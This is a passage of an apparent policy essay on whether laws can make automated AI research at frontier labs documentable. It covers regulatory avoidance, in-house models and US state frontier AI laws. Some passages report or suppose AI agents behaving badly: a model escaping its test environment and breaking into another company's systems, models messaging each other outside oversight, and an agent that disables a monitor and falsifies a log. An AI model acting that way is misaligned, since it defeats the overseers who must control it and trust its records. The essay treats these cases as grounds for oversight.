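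OpenAI's UK submission also contains some evidence for the Brussels effect. In it, OpenAI expects developers with a European presence to comply with whatever standards the EU's AI Office accepts for labelling AI-generated content. Labelling is cheaper than documenting research, so the comparison is not exact. Still, OpenAI expected compliance in the EU while warning the UK about departures. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) observe in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the UK lacks both the EU's power to shape markets and the US's direct influence over the AI industry. A threat to leave such a country is more credible.

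### Ways around a rule without moving the lab

A lab may not need to move to avoid strict rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogues ways companies could obey the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose, which it calls "avoision" because it falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The paper cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add 17% to development costs. Breaking the law outright is riskier than avoision, since fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

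Yew and colleagues sort the strategies into three tiers. In the first, a company puts its activity outside the law's scope. It might run a model abroad, have a person there read the output and make a decision that affects Europeans, then argue that Europe received a human decision, not an AI output. They compare this with seed producers who used radiation and chemicals to alter crops when the EU began regulating genetic modification. The resulting crops had qualities similar to those of genetically modified crops but did not meet the legal definition.

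In the second tier, the company claims an exemption. The Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a company could classify commercial work as research and later use the results in products. Japan similarly used a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

In the third tier, the company accepts that the Act applies but claims a category with lighter duties. It could, for example, market a teaching tool as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. Chrysler designed one of its cars to count as a light truck under US environmental rules. Light trucks were subject to an import tax, so the company imported the cars as passenger vehicles and then removed their rear seats.

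Most of these strategies are hypotheses, and Yew and colleagues say that companies' avoidance of the Act has been little documented so far. They show that moving is only one option, and perhaps not the cheapest. If Calder can call its work exempt research without leaving Dublin, it has little reason to move the work to the Gulf. A government that saw no labs leaving could therefore wrongly conclude that its mandate was working.

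Moving the computers to another jurisdiction does not always avoid a law. When users sued Google under Illinois's biometric privacy law, the company argued that the law did not apply because the processing happened on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, focusing on the fact that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

### The reply that safety rules need not cost the lead

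In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the belief that countries must give up AI safety rules to stay ahead, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says this belief assumes that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows development, and that racing ahead makes a country safer.

Abiri reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Companies release models openly, models leak, and researchers take what they know to new jobs. This weakens the example in which Calder's rival ends up twice as capable, because Calder could copy some of the rival's methods and catch up.

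But short leads can also make delay more dangerous, because a lab that is only a few months ahead could lose first place over a few months of paperwork. Abiri's evidence comes mostly from the period before AI agents did much of the labs' research. If automated research gives an advantage that compounds, and labs keep their methods secret, rivals may find it harder to catch up than they did in 2024.

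Abiri's evidence that regulation need not slow companies is mixed. The most relevant example is IBM, which reports that adopting common standards for recording where data came from cut the time needed to clear data for use by 58% for outside data and 62% for its own. IBM is assessing its own programme, but the result is plausible because good records save work for people who need the information later. These savings may offset some of the legibility tax.

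Abiri's other examples compare good regulation with worse regulation. The UK financial regulator's sandbox, which lets companies test new products under supervision, cut the average time to authorise a product by 40% compared with the regulator's usual process. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Both cases show that a regulator can become faster, but neither shows that companies would be slower without an approval process. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do slow companies, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

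His strongest point against displacement is that China regulates too. Since 2023 it has required security assessments before companies release generative AI to the public, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed one. If Chinese labs are also burdened by regulation, a mandate elsewhere puts the labs it covers at less of a disadvantage. But ERNIE Bot also shows that an approval rule can delay a company by half a year. China's assessment also applies before release, so it may do little to slow the research itself.

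Abiri argues that a country that drops its rules to get ahead gains a few months at most, after which its adversaries have the same dangerous capabilities and nobody has the safeguards. That is a reason to accept losing some research to countries with lighter rules, even where the warnings about this are correct.

### Pollution, token sales and stem cells

Economists have long tested a similar prediction, the pollution haven hypothesis, which holds that dirty industries will move to countries with weak environmental rules. Abiri cites a 2017 survey of this research by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. They found some adverse effects on trade, jobs and plant location, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but these were small compared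 with the effects of factors like transport costs and the quality of local workers. The benefits of the new technology did not seem large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs, so the survey supports Abiri on relocation more than on speed.

Factories are an imperfect guide to AI research. They stay in place because they are expensive to abandon and their products are expensive to ship. Skilled workers and existing investment also tie a lab to its location, but it can send one experiment abroad without moving anything else. The pollution studies therefore suggest that moderate costs will rarely cause whole labs to leave, but they are much weaker evidence about whether labs will move individual projects.

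Selling digital tokens is closer to research in this respect. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in its DAO Report that some companies raising money through token sales might be breaking securities law. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether token sales then shifted to Europe. Issuers could sell to buyers anywhere, so moving may have been cheap. Europe had no comparable regulatory change at the time, which makes it more plausible that US enforcement caused any sudden shift that month.

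Researchers could use the same method to test a legibility mandate, by comparing where labs worked before and after it took effect. The data would be harder to find, because token issuers had to advertise their sales to find buyers, whereas labs have no reason to announce where they run experiments. Without a duty to record the location of research, a government might never learn how much research its mandate had pushed elsewhere.

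The US dispute over stem cells shows that research can also move within a country. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Researchers could still use other funds, and in 2004 Californians voted to provide $3 billion for stem-cell research in their state. Bush's rule resembles a condition on a grant more than a legal duty, so it is weak evidence about mandates. But it suggests that when one government restricts research, another may pay to attract it.

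### Getty Images v Stability AI

The closest precedent in AI is an English copyright case. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company that developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on Getty's photographs without permission. Getty had to show that the copying took place in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* reports that Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial because it lacked evidence of training there. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that Getty also dropped its database right claim because it depended on the same facts.

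Stability's London headquarters made no difference, because this part of copyright law depends on where the conduct happens, not where the company is based. The court never decided whether the training would have been lawful in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge later added wording to the court's order to make that clear.

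None of this shows that Stability trained its model abroad to avoid UK law. A company might rent foreign computers because they are cheaper or available sooner. The result for Getty was the same whatever the reason. A rule about conduct can fail to apply even when nobody is trying to avoid it, and the person who must prove where the work happened may have little access to the evidence.

Getty also had a fallback argument that did not depend on where Stability trained the model. UK law forbids companies to import or deal in an "infringing copy" if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright (legal blog post, *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*). On 4 November 2025 the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins,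 *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, 2025). But she rejected the claim because the model does not contain or store copies of the pictures (Latham & Watkins, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, 2025). Getty won only a limited finding of trademark infringement.

In Getty Images v Stability AI, the court found that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty's photographs. A finished model likewise contains no record of the experiments behind it, so a legibility mandate that regulated only the contents of imported models would miss undocumented research abroad.

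On 16 December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal against the rejection of this claim, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, companies that bring a foreign-trained model into the UK could infringe copyright there, and training abroad would offer less protection. The appeal won't revive the original claim about training, which Getty withdrew.

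### Recital 106 and training abroad

The EU AI Act avoids Getty's problem because its copyright duty applies wherever a model was trained. Providers of general-purpose AI models must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, applies this to every provider that places such a model on the EU market, so that none gains an advantage there by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. The AI Office can therefore ask to see the policy without first proving where the model was trained.

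But recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties. The Act itself requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and Yew and colleagues say it is an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU. If it does not, a provider could meet the Act's requirement with a policy that permits training abroad under looser rules.

OpenAI objected to extending UK copyright law in a similar way. It argued that copyright is territorial, and that restricting training that is lawful in another country would infringe that country's sovereignty. It gave the example of a developer in Japan who might not know which rightsholder to pay for a work if the UK rightsholder is different from the Japanese one. A duty to keep records creates less conflict of this kind, since a lab can usually document an experiment without breaking local law.

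OpenAI's objection bears on its warning about relocation, because developers can avoid a rule by training elsewhere only if the rule does not apply to models brought back into the country.

### Threats to leave and actual departures

In May 2023 Reuters reported, in a story Abiri cites, that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed and later signed the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI made the remark about leaving while legislators were still negotiating the Act, when a threat could influence the text and do the company very little harm.

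California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the AI models that cost the most to train. OpenAI opposed it and warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that it applied to any company doing business in California, so moving the headquarters would not avoid it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so OpenAI's prediction was never tested.

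Six months after the veto, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws of this kind. That request is more informative than the warning, because a company that could easily avoid California's rules by leaving would have less reason to seek federal protection from them.

Surveys of companies' intentions are also hard to interpret. Abiri cites a survey by Tech Nation, a UK network for technology companies, in which 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. In its evidence to Parliament, Tech Nation stressed shortages of investment and skilled staff. Founders who are considering a move may not make one, and those who do may be leaving for reasons other than regulation.

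Relocation could still happen without an announcement, because a lab can keep all its existing offices and put each new project somewhere else. A government that watches only for closures would miss this, and much of the new research could already be abroad by the time the change became visible. In its UK submission, OpenAI described large data centres as long-term commitments that companies make where the law supports them, and said that US copyright exceptions had made its investment there possible. Other factors, such as the price of energy, also affect these decisions, so the law may matter less than OpenAI suggests.

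## The view that in-house research escapes without moving

A lab that starts each new project abroad still has to find chips there and people to run them. The third view holds that a lab can escape the rules without moving. If a law's duties begin when a product goes on sale, the lab can do its research in the regulator's own jurisdiction, as long as the AI systems doing the work stay inside the company.

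### The argument from product law

Product law usually applies when goods change hands. A toy maker has to make sure a toy is safe before selling it, because strangers bear the risk after the sale and inspectors can see the sale happen. Until then, the maker can build and break as many prototypes as it likes. Similarly, a baker has to list the ingredients in a loaf but not describe the failed batches that led to the recipe.

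Suppose the law likewise applies its duties to an AI model only if the model is sold. Calder never sells its best model and uses it only to build the next one, so the duties never apply to it, wherever Calder is based. If Calder sells the next model, the duties apply only to that one.

An in-house model, unlike a prototype, is already in use. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run in-house models, including "helpful-only" versions designed to comply with any request, with fewer safeguards than the versions they sell. Companies may also let these models change company code or start training runs. How a company uses these models determines which products exist later and how soon.

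Regulators sometimes step in before anything is sold. Drug companies must send the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans before testing begins, and government inspectors work on site at US nuclear plants. Legislators could treat AI research in the same way. But Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the frontier AI rules that lawmakers in the EU and the United States passed or proposed in 2025.

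### Unclear scope

The first gap is in which activities the rules cover. Rules often exempt research and regulate use, but a system that designs its successor is doing research and being used at the same time. When Calder's agents test a training method, Calder is running an experiment and also relying on a working system. It could therefore try the strategy Yew and colleagues describe, which is to call commercial work research.

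A law's definition of deployment can also exclude in-house systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to give the federal government their code, training data and model weights on request. But its ban on deploying a system without complying covers only systems released outside the developer's custody, so a lab that refused the request could keep using its model in-house.

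The California and New York laws do not define the "extensive" internal use that triggers some of their duties. According to Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), it is an open question whether the EU AI Act covers in-house models.

### Fixed checks on a changing system

Regulators often assess a product once and assume that it stays roughly the same until the next version. Customers encourage that stability because they dislike software that changes every day. A company has no such reason to keep an in-house model stable. It can keep training the model on its own data, connect it to new tools, or copy it into variants that develop separately. In-house use may also have no definite start date, because staff can move gradually from trying a system out to depending on it.

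Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. In February the company trains it further every day, adds tools and changes how staff use it. By March its abilities may be very different, but the company has reported nothing, because under its own criteria each change was too small to count. A quarterly report would eventually follow, but it would only be a summary.

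Such a rule can miss a large gain that builds up through small changes. Suppose Calder must report any change that makes its in-house model at least 10% more capable on an agreed test, and its agents make 20 changes in three months that each add 3%. Calder doesn't have to report any of them, but together they make the model about 1.8 times as capable as before (1.03^20).

The regulator could close this loophole by comparing each new version with the last one Calder reported. Calder would then have to report after the fourth change, because 1.03^4 is about 1.13. But someone still has to run the test after every change, and if Calder has made a dozen variants, someone has to decide which to compare.

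### Regulators who must already know what to ask for

The third gap is circular. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company's activity before demanding documents, but for an in-house model, the facts needed to establish this, such as the computing power used in training and the model's capabilities, are in those documents. Kwon and Casper note that even a power to request a model's code and weights is of little use to an official who does not know that the model exists. With a register of developers, the official would know which companies to ask, but not which systems they run. Anthropic similarly notes, in discussing how to verify a pause in AI development, that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

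Knowing that the research exists is only the first step in assessing it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of automated research. The reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. They still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions.

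METR had this access because Anthropic cooperated. METR has since published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. A regulator facing an unwilling lab would have much less information.

### A complete file with the research missing

All three gaps concern whether the law reaches the in-house system. Legibility has a fourth gap, which remains even if every rule about released models works perfectly.

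Suppose Calder's in-house model A runs 4,000 experiments to find a way to train model B, and Calder then sells B with a complete and accurate file.

| What a reader might want to know | The file on B | Records of the research, if Calder kept them |
|---|---|---|
| What data and computing power Calder used to train B | Yes | Yes |
| How B did in safety tests | Yes | Yes, with the results for earlier versions |
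| Why Calder chose this training method | A short explanation | The experiments for and against it |
| Whether rejected versions of B behaved badly | No | Yes |
| Whether anyone checked A's reasoning | No | Yes |

Suppose A tends to pick tests that its own candidates pass. That fault would affect B, but a reader of the file would see only good test results. Finding the cause would require the research records, which Calder never had to keep.

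The problem grows if A designs B, B designs C, and Calder sells only C. Neither A nor B then has a file. A lab that sold only every third generation would have no file on two-thirds of its models, and faster research could put more unsold generations between releases.

### How much of the research is automated

OpenAI's own figures suggest that this kind of research is already happening on a large scale. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. This use has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's analysis for the research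 group Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on research and engineering in August, according to Yang Chen's Chinese-language article *Claude already "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work* (2026). AI was at least collaborating in more than 90% of the work measured, but none of that work was fully autonomous.

Most of these figures measure how much the labs use agents, and agents can run for a long time without achieving anything. OpenAI's November update reports results, which are uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and did well at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running trained models). In OpenAI's September figures, more than half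 of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning.

So people still choose the questions, and investigators could ask them why. The experiments that follow are harder to account for. In one Anthropic project, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, designing every experiment themselves after people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale, but it shows that people can now sponsor a research project without designing or running its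 experiments.

How much all this speeds up AI progress is disputed. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observes. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts the fourfold figure but guesses that making labour five times faster would be enough to double progress. If that guess is right, a lab could gain a large and undocumented lead well before its research is fully automated.

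### How far in-house models run ahead

A lab's staff can use a new model before its customers can. Anthropic's March poll was about Mythos Preview, which the company did not release until 7 April, and then only to selected organisations to secure their software. Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's researchers therefore had a model of this class at least ten weeks before the public did.

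*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from one of Anthropic's charts that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on a general capability index than Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

OpenAI's lead may have been shorter. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that spending on agents per researcher rose steeply in late July, and he guesses that this is when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026). The model was public by the time he wrote this on 6 September, so if he is right, the lead was about six weeks at most.

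In both cases the lab eventually sold the model or one like it, so neither case shows a company keeping its best system to itself indefinitely. But tens of thousands of agents can do a lot of work in a few weeks. A limited release also brings less outside scrutiny than a general one. Mythos Preview was available outside the company, which may be enough to trigger a law based on sale, but few outsiders could examine it.

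OpenAI has also restricted models inside the company. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it confined work on that model to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% on Astra-class models but rose by 17.2% on other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

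This evidence comes from a company's own rule over a single week, and moving work to less dangerous models may have been a sensible result. Still, it is a rare measurement of how research responds to a restriction, and most of the affected computing power was moved to other work within the company. A legibility mandate that covered only models above some threshold could have the same effect. Calder might move experiments to models just below the threshold, which nobody would have to record.

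### Labs have to sell something

One reply is that research is too expensive for a lab to stay out of the market for long. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a cycle in which revenue pays for computing power, which leads to better models and more revenue. By his count, the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. A lab that gave up sales would fall behind rivals that kept selling.

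If labs must sell, a duty imposed at sale can reach back to in-house research, on the model of the airline emissions scheme. Calder would know about the duty before starting work on B, so it would have to keep records from the first experiment. Kwon and Casper mention a related penalty of restricting a company's outside sales until it can show that its internal systems comply.

This reply is strong against a lab that never wants to sell, but weaker against one that sells late. Calder can pay for this year's agents with revenue from last year's model. The duty then produces records of the research behind the old model, but the newest system remains undocumented until its own release, which is too late for any harm it causes in-house. Calder could even sell what the model makes, such as software or a drug design, and keep the model.

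The duty also needs a rule about which research counts as "behind" a model. Otherwise, Calder might say that only 60 of the 4,000 experiments led to B and leave out the rest, including most of the warnings and dead ends.

### Incident reports, whistleblowers and voluntary disclosure

Regulators do get some information from inside labs. Several of the new laws require companies to report serious incidents, and California protects some employees who raise concerns. Kwon and Casper consider both useful but limited. An incident report describes a failure, so regulators learn little about normal operations and have nothing to compare the failure with. A whistleblower has to notice a problem, understand that it matters to a regulator and accept the risk to their career.

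Automation makes both incident reporting and whistleblowing harder. Yang reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and that its monitors blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A block doesn't mean that an agent did something dangerous, and hardly any of these cases would count as a reportable incident, but somebody has to decide which ones do. Whistleblowing depends on employees who know what is going on, and there are fewer of them when agents design the experiments.

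The labs also publish information voluntarily, including most of the figures above. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules, according to Fortune (2026). This weakens the idea that labs want to hide this research, at least for the two that publish the most. But a lab can stop publishing when the figures become awkward.

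### The cost to useful experiments

The obvious remedy, a law that covers all in-house research, would burden a lot of harmless work. Kwon and Casper warn that a broad law could discourage useful experiments, while a narrow one would leave loopholes.

Safety research could suffer more than most. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and the Anthropic project on weak supervisors was safety research. According to Yang's figures, in one week in July safety accounted for about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research, but about 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research. If that week was typical, a tax on automated research would fall about twice as heavily on safety work as a tax on all research would.

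The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes identifying the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Above a threshold, companies would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as developing new applications. The proposal is meant to slow research, but legislators could use the same method to choose which research needs records.

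Kwon and Casper describe two ways to draw such a line. A law could apply based on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This tracks risk fairly well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. Or a law could apply once a model has used a set amount of computing power in operation. This is easier to check, but it treats a harmless model that runs for months like a dangerous one. That mistake matters less for record-keeping, because storing logs costs little. Legislators could therefore use a crude computing threshold for logging and keep the stricter duty, that a person must understand the work, for research that changes the next model.

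## The view that the places hosting the labs can set the rule

The fourth view is that the government where a lab works already has the power to make it log its in-house research, even when the lab has nothing to sell. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which can regulate what companies do on its territory whether or not they sell anything there. State officials can sue a lab in local courts and question the people who chose an experiment or approved its results, who may be the only ones able to explain those decisions.

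On this view, Calder cannot avoid the law by keeping its best model in-house, because the law applies once Calder trains the model. Nor can it do so by running a separate, documented line of research for one market, since the state regulates the lab as a whole. The weakness is that a host government has no authority over a rival with no connection to its territory, and a lab can leave, although leaving California is expensive.

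Three US states have passed laws of this kind. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as built on the same core template.

### Which labs the state laws cover

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The company doesn't have to finish or release the model, so Calder would qualify during its first training run of that size.

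Most of the duties about in-house use apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. All three states use this threshold. It excludes small companies, but it also lightens the rules for a lab that is funded by investors and sells nothing, the kind of lab that most concerns people who hold the third view. Ilya Sutskever described such a plan in 2024, when he co-founded Safe Superintelligence and said it would release no product before superintelligence itself.

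SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk can come from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it includes harm during research.

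### "Extensively" in-house

The framework must explain how the lab manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the lab's oversight. It must also explain how the lab reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model or to "use it extensively internally".

None of the three laws defines "extensively". By August, OpenAI staff were using about three days of agent work for each day of human work, which would be hard to describe as anything but extensive internal use. The difficult cases come earlier, such as when twenty Calder engineers spend a week trying a new model on real experiments. The term appears only in the list of things the framework must explain, so Calder in effect chooses its own definition. It must then follow that definition, because the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework.

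Enforcing labs' own promises gives them a reason to promise little. If Calder's framework said that a named researcher must understand every change to its training method, the state could enforce that promise under SB 53. If the framework said only that Calder carries out appropriate reviews, the state would have almost nothing to enforce. New York's wording is slightly stronger, because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

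The fines are also small. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Legislature's analysis. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a lab with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue, and the largest labs earn far more. Bad publicity may worry labs more than the fine.

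### Quarterly summaries

SB 53 requires labs to send California's Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not that use is extensive. A lab that stopped making assessments would have nothing to summarise, though it would probably be breaking its own framework. The law also does not specify what an assessment must contain, so a lab that assessed its models superficially would have little of substance to report.

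A California developer can also choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. In New York, the change needs the agreement of the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will run the RAISE Act.

The summaries are confidential. According to the legislative analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have made risk assessments of in-house models public. The final law exempts the summaries from public records requests, and the state must limit access to officials who need it. Confidentiality may encourage labs to be more candid, but outside researchers can't compare one quarter's summary with the next or with what the lab later publishes.

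New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. SB 53's rules on sharing cover incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but do not mention the summaries. An official in Sacramento who noticed something worrying about Calder's agents would have a clear route for sending an incident report to Washington, but not for sending the quarterly summary.

### Fifteen days or 72 hours

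All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same way. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm: someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and a person is hurt, a loss of control causes death or injury, or a catastrophic risk materialises. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It requires no injury and is the kind most likely to occur during automated research.

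Suppose one of Calder's agents disables a monitor and falsifies a log to hide it. Engineers find the false log on 3 March, and on 10 March Calder's safety team concludes that the event meets the definition. California allows 15 days from discovery, so the report is due by 18 March if Calder discovered the incident when it found the log. New York allows 72 hours from the team's conclusion, or from when Calder learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Depending on how much Calder learned from the log, the New York report could be due as early as 6 March. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting once Calder has enough facts for a reasonable belief. In all three states, Calder must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

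An incident report must include whether the event was linked to internal use, but many worrying events fall below the reporting threshold. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) discusses an incident this summer in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI never intended to release the model. It published a detailed account on 26 August, more than a month later, and according to Huxiu no law required it to. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage could fall outside the state definitions unless the model also deceived its developer in the way they describe.

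Huxiu adds that outside safety experts found a gap in OpenAI's account. The experts reported that staff had seen models communicating through a message board of their own in May and June, and had let training continue. If that is right, the decision to continue is the kind of event a record of research would preserve, but none of the state laws requires a lab to write it down.

### Registration in New York

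New York will have a list of the companies its RAISE Act covers, while California's regulators have no such list for SB 53. Under the New York State Senate's text of the act, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model even partly in the state. The statement gives the developer's names, main address, New York offices, major owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, and the state publishes the list of filers. Developers also share the cost of running the state office that oversees them.

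The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus whatever the developer owes towards the office's costs. Kwon and Casper point out that registration identifies the developers but not their in-house systems. An official would know that Calder exists and whom to call, but not that it has model A or what the model does.

The rest of the Act also requires some tie between the model and New York. Calder's current model probably has one if New Yorkers use it, but it is less clear that the in-house model A does. If no one in New York helps to build or run model A, the Act may not apply to it, even though Calder is a registered developer. If even one Calder researcher directs model A's agents from Manhattan, the Act arguably does apply. The scope of the law therefore depends on where staff work, and a lab can move staff more cheaply than its headquarters.

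New York has an unusual power to go further, because the Act allows the office to make rules and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples include providing more information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. The office might try to use this power to require records of automated research. A lab would probably reply that the Act is about catastrophic risk, and that a general duty to document research goes beyond it. Still, New York could test the idea without passing another law.

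According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Act on 19 December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. The final version aligned many definitions with California's.

### What Illinois adds

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Huxiu reported that the Act makes development itself a trigger for legal duties, but the text only partly supports this. The Act's registration duty forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and New York's registration duty uses the same verbs. The Illinois transparency report, however, is due only when a developer releases a model or a substantially modified version, as Huxiu also notes.

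The more important addition is a yearly audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, it must hire an independent third party to check whether it complies with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and take no copies.

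An auditor would check whether Calder followed its own framework. If the framework promises a human review before model A starts new training runs, the auditor needs evidence that the reviews took place, which may mean reading research logs. Of the requirements in these laws, the Illinois audit therefore comes closest to checking how research was done. But the auditor can read only the records Calder kept, and if Calder never promised to review experiments, nobody has to show that it reviewed them.

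Calder must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The state may ask for access to the report, but the Act lets Calder redact that version too. An Illinois official would therefore rely largely on the auditor's judgement about the parts Calder had withheld.

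### Records that the laws create, and those they don't

| Record | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Published framework on catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Summary of risk from in-house use | Quarterly, confidential | Quarterly, confidential | Quarterly, confidential |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
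| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| List of in-house models | No | No | No |
| Log of the experiments behind a model | No | No | No |
| Reasons for choosing a training method | No | No | No |

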